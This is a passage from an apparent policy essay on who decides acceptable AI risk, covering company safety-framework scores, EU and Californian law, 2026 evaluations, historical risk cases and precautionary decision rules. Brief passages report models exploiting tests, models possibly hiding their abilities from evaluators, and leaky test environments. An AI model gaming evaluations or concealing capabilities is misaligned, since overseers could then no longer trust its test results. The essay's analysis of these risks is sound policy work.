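SaferAI's researchers found clauses of this kind in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that they examined, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Anthropic added that it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. This position is reasonable for a company that cannot control its competitors, but it is also a good argument for giving somebody authority over all developers.

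### How the frameworks score

SaferAI's researchers scored each of the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The table shows each framework's overall score, its score for setting a risk tolerance, and its score on a criterion about consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators.

| Company | Overall | Setting a risk tolerance | Consulting the public or regulators |
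|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Some companies describe the harm they want to prevent. xAI specifies more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the twelve companies states what probability of such harm it would accept, so readers cannot tell whose limit is stricter. A company that tolerated a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths would accept far fewer expected deaths than one that tolerated a one-in-a-hundred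 chance of 100.

Google DeepMind scored 10% for consultation for using research and information from industry forums, which is not evidence that it asked the public. The other 11 companies scored zero, meaning the researchers found no mention of consultation in their frameworks. A company could have consulted people without recording it there, but if public views had shaped any of these limits, at least one of the 12 frameworks would probably mention it.

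Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI technologists set risk tolerances without democratic deliberation. The scores support the factual part of this charge but do not show that the public would have chosen stricter limits. Khlaaf and West direct the charge at AI safety organisations as well as companies, and SaferAI's own marking scheme gives them some support. The consultation criterion makes up about 0.9% of the total under the scheme's published weights, and a company could earn full marks on it by seeking guidance from a regulator, without consulting the public.

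There are other reasons to treat the scores with caution. SaferAI disclosed that it had contributed to G42's framework, which came third. This is close to the double role that Jackson and colleagues warn against. The researchers also graded documents rather than behaviour, so a careful company that publishes little may score badly. They note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Rankings depend on what the assessor looks for. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

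Inexperience does not fully explain the companies' low scores. The standard is demanding, because nuclear and aviation firms have had decades to develop their practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges this and calls its criteria aspirational. But a company that adopted the best existing practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

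### Who decides under the law

The European Union's AI Act lets different people decide which risks are acceptable, depending on how AI is used. The legislature judged the risk of a few uses unacceptable and banned them. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act requires developers to reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. The developer will usually be the first to judge whether it is.

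The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. A developer can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework. The Code asks the company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, justify them, and go ahead only if the model meets them. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can demand changes and ultimately order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power to overrule the company partly answers the objection about domination, although the company still writes the first version of the limit. The Code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define this and that experts have not agreed on what it is.

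In a law known as SB 53, California's legislators themselves defined a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. They did not set an acceptable probability, and left developers to assess the risk and publish their own frameworks. A developer that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The fines make these commitments more credible, but also give developers a reason to keep them vague.

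In Europe, much of the detail for high-risk systems will come from technical standards, which private standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU has recognised a standard, the law presumes that a developer who follows it has met the duties it covers. Critics object that committees of specialists will end up settling questions of value. For example, a hiring program might wrongly reject qualified women slightly more often than qualified men. If a standard permits a gap of two percentage points, the committee has decided how much unequal treatment is acceptable. If the standard only requires the developer to measure the gap and keep it acceptably small, the developer decides, and in either case job applicants may have no say.

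Defenders can reply that no parliament could write detailed tests for thousands of products, and that a standard at least puts the limit in writing. This is a good reason to let specialists decide how to measure the gap, but a legislature or regulator could still set the two-point limit, as aviation regulators do for failure rates.

### Tests and decisions in 2026

A single scoring rule can greatly change the result of a capability test. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it reported three time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time): 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The difference depends on how METR scores cheating, where a model exploits the test instead of doing the task properly. The time horizon is higher if a successful cheat counts as a success rather than a failure. If a company had set a capability threshold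 at 40 hours, about a working week, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the scoring rule.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the result is for. An employer who wants reliable work should treat cheating as failure. Someone who fears what criminals could do with the model might see it as a sign of ability, since outwitting a test can take considerable skill. Douglas found the same problem with borderline tumours in rats. Here, the highest of the three figures is more than 20 times the lowest. METR handled this well by publishing all three, but a company with a single threshold would still have to choose one.

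Developers also learned in 2026 that some test environments they had assumed to be isolated were not. One such mistake can affect many assessments at once. Murray and colleagues say their own method has a similar weakness because it assumes AI test results are accurate. If evaluators fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model hides them, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other factor if analysts included it.

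These failures support the critics' claim that experts can overlook their own assumptions. They are weaker evidence for public deliberation, because a citizens' assembly would be unlikely to find a gap in a test environment, and a second team of engineers with no stake in the result would have a better chance.

Anthropic's change of policy is stronger evidence for the critics' political claim. In February 2026, the company rewrote its framework and moved away from its commitment to pause unilaterally. SaferAI had given the previous version its highest overall score and its joint-highest mark for the commitment to halt development when safeguards fell short. Anthropic gave detailed reasons for the change, and some people argue that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, for example because an evaluator who knows that one finding would halt the whole company has a reason to avoid that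 finding. But Anthropic could make the change itself, without having to persuade a regulator as an aircraft manufacturer would if it thought a safety limit too rigid.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the year's best evidence for the defenders of expert assessment. The company had planned to release the model but held it back because of internal tests, which counts against the suspicion that internal assessors approve whatever their employer wants to sell. A public consultation could not have replaced those tests. But this is only one case, and outsiders cannot tell how close OpenAI's other models came to being held back, because the company has not said what probability of severe harm it would accept.

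## Case histories from nuclear power, farming and genetics

Most of the decisions AI companies have made about their models are too recent for anyone to know their results. Nuclear power, farming and genetics have longer histories, so people can compare what experts said with what happened afterwards.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer, to estimate how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do. No commercial reactor had melted down, so he had no accidents to count. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen proposed to calculate the probabilities of a great many chains of component failures and add them up. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor regulation, published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, often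 called WASH-1400.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one fault, such as a broken cooling pipe, and works forward, branching wherever a safety system could succeed or fail. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward to its possible causes. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the core melts if the emergency cooling then fails. The cooling fails if the power is out, which has a 0.75% chance, or if both pumps fail. If each pump independently has a 5% chance of failing, both fail 0.25% of the time. The fault tree gives the cooling about a 1% chance of failing, so the event tree gives a meltdown by this route about once in 100,000 reactor-years.

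The team counted all the routes to a meltdown it could find and put the chance of one at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. According to the executive summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people was about the same as the chance that a meteorite would. Morris Udall, a congressman who oversaw nuclear policy, objected to how people used such claims. He told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, that the study had helped to pass a law limiting companies' liability for nuclear accidents.

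The NRC set up a review at Udall's request, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, with both critics and defenders of the study among its members. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method the best available tool for estimating accident probabilities and wanted regulators to use it more. The method had already exposed a weak valve arrangement, the largest contributor to the meltdown risk in one type of reactor, and engineers had dealt with the problem.

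The reviewers rejected the study's confidence in its numbers. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the margins of error were "greatly understated". The team had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and dealt poorly with failures that share a cause. The reviewers also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems. The team had also overstated the risk in one respect, by giving little credit for improvisation like that of the Browns Ferry operators, who kept the reactor cool during the fire with pumps meant for other purposes.

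Lewis and colleagues especially criticized the executive summary, which most of the public and policymakers read instead of the full report. The summary understated the uncertainty and the possible harm. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history of the project, similarly describes the team as presenting very low probabilities with more confidence than the limited data justified.

The NRC accepted the review's findings in January 1979 in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issues Policy Statement on Reactor Safety Study* (1979). Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and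 regulation did not adequately reflect that finding.

The accident cast more doubt on the study's estimate of the overall probability of a meltdown. American commercial reactors had by then run for a combined 500 years or so. At the estimated 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5%. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a defence of the study from the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study had probably overestimated the risk, and had underestimated it by a factor of four at most. Even at four times the study's estimate, the chance would have been only about 10%. One partial meltdown could still be bad luck, but it gave regulators good reason to trust the study's list of weak points more than its overall probability.

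The case supports hostile expert review more than lay participation. Udall's political pressure mattered, but it took specialists to find the statistical errors. Lewis and colleagues complained that, in reactor safety, a "peer comment" had come to mean "anything written by anybody to anybody asserting anything about anything". Responsible criticism got lost among the other comments, and some NRC staff had become too defensive to distinguish it from the rest.

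### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium onto British hills. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, including parts of Cumbria in north-west England, but said the ban would last only three weeks.

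This promise was based on a reasonable calculation. The concentration of caesium in a lamb halves about every 12 days, so after three weeks it falls to about 30% of its original level. A lamb that started at three times the legal limit would end up just below the limit, provided it ate no more caesium.

The scientists assumed that the soil would trap the caesium before it could get into new grass. This was true of the lowland clay soils that earlier researchers had studied, but the Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and plants keep taking it up. After three weeks, the government extended the ban indefinitely. The last restrictions in Britain ended in 2012.

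The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and reported in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that the scientists had also ignored what the farmers knew about sheep. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. The farmers knew the flocks would soon strip this grass bare because there was so little of it. Some farmers followed advice to wait before selling and lost compensation because they missed the deadline.

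In one experiment, scientists spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in on them to test its effect. Farmers warned that hill sheep, which were used to roaming, would lose condition in a pen and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead, and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the nearby coast. Scientists replied that they could identify its source from the ratio of two caesium isotopes, which was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and ten to one in typical material from Sellafield. They later conceded that only about half the caesium they observed came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers were therefore right to doubt the official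 account, but this did not prove their more serious suspicion that the authorities had known about the contamination and covered it up.

The two kinds of mistake call for different remedies. A farmer could have prevented the bentonite failure but would not have known how caesium behaves in peat. Some ecologists told Wynne they had known this and had warned the government, whose advisers were mostly concerned with physics. The remedy for the soil mistake was a wider range of experts. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that followed Wynne's approach, treats as unimpressive the finding that local people distrusted experts and struggled with the science. That criticism applies less to the bentonite trial, where the farmers' prediction came true.

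### BSE

In 1986, vets in Britain identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. A committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded in 1989 that the risk to people was "remote". Its members relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for centuries with no sign that it infected people. They added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

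Ministers repeated the reassurance but left out much of the warning. In 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The microbiologist Richard Lacey called for the slaughter of infected herds, but officials treated him as an alarmist. In March 1996, the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and had probably caught it from infected cattle. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain.

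"Remote" could describe either the risk to any one person or the chance that BSE could infect people at all. The risk to each person was indeed small, since 178 deaths are about one for every 320,000 people in Britain. But a minister also needed to know whether BSE could infect people, and it could. When scientists first raised the question, nobody could tell whether it would eventually kill a hundred people or many thousands.

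Lord Phillips, a senior judge, led an inquiry that reported in 2000. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, the inquiry found that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. But the government had been "preoccupied" with preventing alarm, and had repeatedly called beef safe without explaining that people might catch the disease. The inquiry called this campaign of reassurance a mistake.

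The chairman of SEAC, the government's expert committee on BSE, had also written that it had "a high degree of confidence" that the beef in shops was safe. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003) endorses the inquiry's criticism that two ministries had virtually delegated policy to this committee, and argues that such committees should only advise. But elected politicians share the blame, because Southwood's committee had stated what would follow if it was wrong, and ministers were free to tell the public.

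### Consensus conferences in Denmark

In Denmark, ordinary citizens had been questioning experts in public since 1987. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces the idea to an American procedure in which medical specialists met to agree on the value of a treatment. The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that assessed new technologies, replaced the specialists with lay people. It wanted to show policymakers the social side of a technology and to start an informed public debate.

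According to Participedia, the Board ran more than 20 of these consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, with citizens chosen by lot. The citizens attended briefings and set the agenda, then spent several days hearing and questioning experts and wrote a report that all of them could support.

The Context Institute describes a 1992 panel on the genetic manipulation of animals that called engineering new pets "entirely unacceptable" but approved using the same methods to develop a cancer treatment. The panel was judging which purposes justified the technique, and it could not have done that by estimating the probability of harm.

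The panel's conclusions influenced later legislation. After the first conference, in 1987, parliament excluded genetic work on animals from a research programme. Some members of parliament may have wanted these outcomes anyway, so we can't be sure how much the conferences affected the votes. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and concluded that participation should assist political decisions rather than replace them. The conferences also depended on political goodwill, and the government dissolved the Board in 2011.

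### GM Nation?

While deciding whether to let farmers grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, the British government paid for a much larger exercise in the summer of 2003, a six-week public debate called GM Nation? The BSE crisis had damaged trust in official science, and protesters were destroying trial crops. The government promised to listen to the public as well as its scientific advisers.

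*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the UK's GM Nation? debate on genetically modified crops worked. Eight workshops with members of the public and one with people already active on the issue helped to choose the questions. Anyone could then attend one of six national meetings, about 40 regional ones or more than 600 local ones. About 20,000 people attended, and organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires on paper or through a website.

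People who give up an evening to discuss GM crops usually have strong views about them already. The organisers foresaw this, so as a check on the open meetings they recruited 77 other people, a broad cross-section of the population, into ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and its members studied the subject in between. The small number of people limited the value of this check, since even a random sample of 77 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on a result of 50%.

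Rowe and colleagues, the debate's official evaluators, were not paid by its organisers. They put the same questions to a representative sample of the public and found that the debate's participants were more hostile to GM food than the public sample. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported their conclusion that the debate had exaggerated the strength of opposition in Britain. A parliamentary committee was harsher in *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), calling the exercise "an opportunity missed" that had mostly reached people who already held views on GM. It blamed the government for allowing too little time and money, and for releasing the scientific and economic reviews too late to inform the discussion.

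The debate had little visible effect on policy. In March 2004, the government rejected GM beet and oilseed rape, whose cultivation had harmed wildlife in field trials, and approved one GM maize with conditions. Those decisions followed the trial results much more closely than the views expressed at the meetings. Participants could fairly complain that ministers had ignored them, though ministers could point out that the participants did not represent the country. A panel chosen by lot would have been much more representative, but ministers could still have ignored it.

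### Asilomar

Scientists have also restricted their own research without waiting for the public or a regulator. In 1974, a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They feared a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In February 1975, about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next.

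They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. For some experiments, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The scientists had little data, so they ranked the dangers largely by judgement. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as evidence accumulated. The feared epidemics never came, but this does not show how much the safeguards helped.

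The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. This made agreement easier but excluded the questions on which scientists had the least claim to special authority. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that the scientists were making public policy in private.

In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard University, suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents to study them. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research proceed with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed. The process delayed the research briefly, and the board's conclusion was close to the scientists' own. One city's experience cannot show that this would usually happen, but it is some evidence against the assumption that non-experts will panic.

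### When alarm feeds on itself

Panics do happen, and regulators who respond to them can waste money and neglect greater dangers. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe how belief in a danger can spread with little new evidence. Suppose one parent blames a child's illness on buried chemicals. A neighbour with no evidence of her own assumes the parent must know something. Another neighbour hears the story from both and mistakes it for two separate reports. Someone else has doubts but keeps quiet for fear of seeming callous, so the belief appears unanimous. Kuran and Sunstein add that activists may set off such a cascade deliberately, and that the results can be good or bad.

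One of their examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old chemical dump. In the late 1970s, waste came to the surface and residents campaigned to leave. The authorities eventually moved hundreds of families, and the case helped bring about a costly national programme to clean up toxic sites. Another is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989, a large American television audience heard that Alar could cause cancer in children. Apple sales collapsed, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar within months.

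Kuran and Sunstein consider the public reactions to Love Canal and Alar far out of proportion to the danger, but this is disputed. Later state studies of former Love Canal residents found no clear rise in cancer overall, but did find more birth defects than expected among their children. The Environmental Protection Agency had already decided to seek a ban on Alar before the broadcast, because of tumours in laboratory animals, so the audience may have exaggerated a risk that regulators already recognised. People can also disagree about how much protection children deserve without anyone misjudging the probability of harm.

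The evidence is firmer that fear can make people ignore probabilities. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water. They would pay the same amount to remove the risk even when it was ten times as great.

Kuran and Sunstein want institutions that better protect officials from sudden public demands, and they want the public to have better access to scientific information. These proposals fit Alar better than BSE. British officials were also trying to prevent an overreaction to BSE, and in doing so they left the public less informed about a danger that turned out to be real. Protecting officials from pressure is safer when the public can see the evidence they are using, including evidence against their conclusions.

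### Aviation

Quantified assessment by experts has worked well in aviation. The chance of dying on an airline flight has fallen greatly since the 1970s, even as traffic has grown. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the improvement, but so does the systematic search for failures that could bring down an aircraft.

Engineers cannot use test flights to confirm that a design meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 333 years to fly that long. Manufacturers therefore rely on fault trees, much as Rasmussen did, with the advantage that individual parts fail often enough to provide data. After a crash, independent investigators also publish the causes, and regulators can order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

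Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after part of this system weakened. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, faulty readings from a single sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, and the regulator had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing. After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide until Boeing had changed the automatic system. Passengers had no part in finding or correcting the fault, and it is hard to see what they could have added to the engineering.

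### How far the cases carry over to AI

Scholars rarely write case histories of assessments that went right. If experts assessed 1,000 technologies and got 20 badly wrong, a study of those 20 could explain how experts fail but not how often. Kuran and Sunstein chose their examples to illustrate panics, so their evidence has the same weakness. Hindsight also makes mistakes look more obvious than they were. The comparison between BSE and scrapie was not foolish in 1989, and if it had held, few people would remember Southwood's report.

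A fair test would compare many similar hazards, some assessed by experts alone and others with public participation, chosen without regard to how they turned out. None of these histories comes close. They are good evidence that particular mistakes can happen, such as leaving the uncertainty out of a summary or ignoring people who know local conditions. An AI company can check its own assessments for the same mistakes.

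Some of the remedies are harder to copy for AI because the systems change so quickly. Rasmussen's study took three years and the Lewis review another year, but reactor designs changed slowly. An AI company may replace its model several times in that period.

Secrecy is a further obstacle. Lewis and colleagues found WASH-1400 "inscrutable", but they had the whole report and the cooperation of the people who knew it best. The Cumbrian farmers could watch scientists at work on their own land. One saw 13 or 14 sheep fail a radiation test, then only three fail when the tester measured them again, and concluded that the readings were less certain than officials claimed. People outside an AI company seldom see its tests being run, so they depend on what the company or its chosen evaluators publish.

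Private control of AI matters most for public participation. Denmark's panels reported to a parliament that could change the law, and Cambridge's board reported to a council that could stop the experiments. GM Nation? at least addressed a government that could approve or refuse the crops. If an AI company alone decides whether to release a model, a citizens' panel can make recommendations, but no public authority has to respond to them.

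## Alternative rules for deciding under uncertainty

Anyone deciding whether to go ahead with an AI system, such as a company board or a parliament, needs a rule for turning experts' estimates into a decision. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Critics of technocratic risk assessment have proposed other rules, partly because expected value cannot be calculated without probabilities.

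Suppose that developing a powerful AI system now would benefit society by 10 units, or harm it by 1,000 units if it caused a catastrophe. Waiting would bring no benefit or harm.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop now** | +10 | −1,000 |
| **Wait** | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that developing causes a catastrophe, developing has the higher expected value when

10(1 − p) − 1,000p > 0, or p < 10/1,010 ≈ 1%.

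If experts can say only that the chance lies between 0.1% and 10%, the expected value of developing could be anything from a gain of about 9 to a loss of 91, so the rule can't determine whether to develop or wait. Averaging the two figures doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on which average is used. The ordinary average is about 5%, which clearly favours waiting, but the geometric mean (ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher) is 1%, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

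### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have established that something causes serious harm. For decades, regulators often did not act against a suspected danger because nobody had proved that it caused harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos and lung disease.

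Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against it. The declaration is about the environment, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle now extends to public health and to dangerous technologies in general, and applies it to existential threats from AI.

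In the example, suppose a safeguard costs 0.4 units and halves the chance of catastrophe. Even if that chance is only 0.1%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of about 0.5 units. It is therefore worth its cost anywhere in the experts' range, and a developer could not use their disagreement as an excuse to leave it out. A safeguard with the same effect that costs 2 units is worth it only if the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.4%, so a regulator again needs a probability to decide whether it is cost-effective.

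The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial because everybody already accepts that absolute proof is unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that the weak version rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are unknown, as cost-benefit analysis can. Steel's view has historical support, since opponents of regulation have often argued that the evidence of harm was not yet conclusive.

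The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle came from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists in January 1998. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), an account by the environmental group that convened the meeting, reports their complaint that under risk assessment new products get the benefit of the doubt and victims have to prove harm. The participants' statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whereas the Rio Declaration mentions only serious or irreversible damage.

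Under this version, the developer in the example would have to wait, because it cannot show that the chance of catastrophe is below 1%. How much the rule prohibits depends on the standard of proof. SEHN says that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its "harmlessness". If this means a zero chance of harm, no test could prove it, and the rule would prohibit nearly every technology. If it means a chance below some limit, a developer could try to meet the standard, but someone would have to set the limit.

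Some versions combine features of both. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* describes one by the risk researcher Terje Aven, under which people must either take precautions or give up the activity once certain conditions hold, even if the precautions are not cost-effective.

Every version also needs a condition for when it applies, since people can imagine almost anything leading to disaster. One option is a minimum probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses one such rule for AI welfare, which calls for fairly cheap measures to reduce suffering in any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. The paper points out that deep uncertainty undermines this rule too, because people who cannot tell which side of the threshold an AI is on cannot apply it with confidence.

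The philosopher David Resnik would instead require a threat to be plausible before it triggers precautions, meaning that there are scientific arguments for it, such as a close analogy with a known danger. This rule does not require an estimate of probability. An AI model that helps criminals break into hospital computers would qualify, because criminals already do so with simpler tools. Specialists would still disagree about whether human extinction qualifies.

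### Choosing the least bad worst case

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of developing is a loss of 1,000 and the worst outcome of waiting is 0, so the maximin choice is to wait. The rule uses no probabilities, so the experts' disagreement makes no difference.

Maximin's main weakness is that it considers only the worst outcome of each option. It would favour waiting even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion, or if developing would gain 10,000 units instead of 10. In a less dramatic example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first, even if the second is 99% likely to yield 15.

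The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and the risky option has unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner later added that the feared outcomes must be realistic.

Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets the original conditions. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt changes. Preventing them would cost about 2% of world production, according to an estimate that even some opponents of action accepted. Gardiner quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated that such a loss would delay a doubling of American income per person from 2060 to 2062. A society might reasonably care little about a two-year delay.

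The condition about gains is the hardest one for AI to meet. People can easily give up the 10 units in the example if they are a slightly better chatbot, but if they are a treatment for a fatal disease, patients would care about them very much and would not regard the 0 from waiting as an acceptable minimum. Gardiner observes that critics of precaution are often disputing whether his conditions hold in a particular case. This observation also helps in understanding disputes about AI, because two people can accept the same rule but disagree about how much society would lose by waiting.

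People can also be pessimistic without ignoring probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. One is ambiguity aversion, the view that when nobody can give a precise probability, people should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. In the example, they would use the 10% figure and wait. If research narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.5%, they would go ahead, since developing has an expected gain of about 5 even at 0.5%. Under maximin, they would still wait.

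The other reason is risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. Someone who gave the catastrophe triple weight would refuse to develop at a 0.5% chance of it, because the weighted loss of 15 would exceed the gain of about 10. More research could change the mind of a person who dislikes ambiguity, but might have no effect on someone who avoids risk.

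Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. If people develop AI and a catastrophe follows, they lose 1,000 units they could have kept. If they wait and developing would have been safe, they miss out on only 10. The rule therefore favours waiting here, but it would favour developing if the possible gain were 2,000. This makes the rule more attractive than maximin to people who think the benefits of AI could be enormous. However, it still ignores probability, so it would favour developing for a gain of 2,000 even if a catastrophe were nearly certain.

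### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precaution is that it forbids every option. Strong precaution, as he defines it, requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Regulation can create such risks too, so the rule forbids both regulating and not regulating.

The example avoided this problem by assuming that waiting was perfectly safe. Suppose instead that the AI system might help to stop a deadly pandemic, so waiting also has some chance of a loss of 1,000. The strong rule now forbids both developing and waiting, because either could lead to catastrophe. Maximin can't choose between them either, since their worst outcomes are equal. If the loss from the pandemic were 1,001, maximin would favour developing, even if the pandemic was far less likely than the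 catastrophe from AI.

Under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Cremer and Kemp criticise, waiting forever would itself be a catastrophe. That would be an argument against a permanent ban on advanced AI, but hardly against a delay of a few years.

Defenders of precaution reply that few of them hold the rule that Sunstein attacks. Most versions apply only to serious harms, and the dangers of acting and of waiting are seldom equal. If the worst result of waiting were a loss of 50 units, maximin would again favour waiting. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any sound version must also consider the risks that precautions create, so that they do not increase the overall danger. This answers the charge of paralysis, but someone must then compare the two dangers, which is the kind of judgement that precaution was supposed to make less necessary.

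The objection is also weaker when waiting is temporary. Suppose a year's delay means losing 1 unit but lets researchers find out whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. If it is 0.1%, society goes ahead with an expected gain of about 8, compared with 9 from developing immediately. If it is 10%, society stops and loses only the 1 unit, whereas developing immediately would have an expected loss of 91. Such a delay is easy to defend for dangers that tests can measure, such as a model's ability to attack hospital networks, but harder to defend if another year of research would not improve the experts' estimates.

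In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein accepts a narrower form of precaution for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Regulators should consider eliminating the worst case, taking into account what they would have to give up and how much worse that outcome is than the worst case of the alternatives. In the original example, waiting gives up 10 units to avoid a loss of 1,000, so his rule favours waiting. If waiting might also lead to a loss of 950, the case for it would be much weaker. His rule is close to Gardiner's, since both depend on how much people would give up for safety.

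### Tolerable risk

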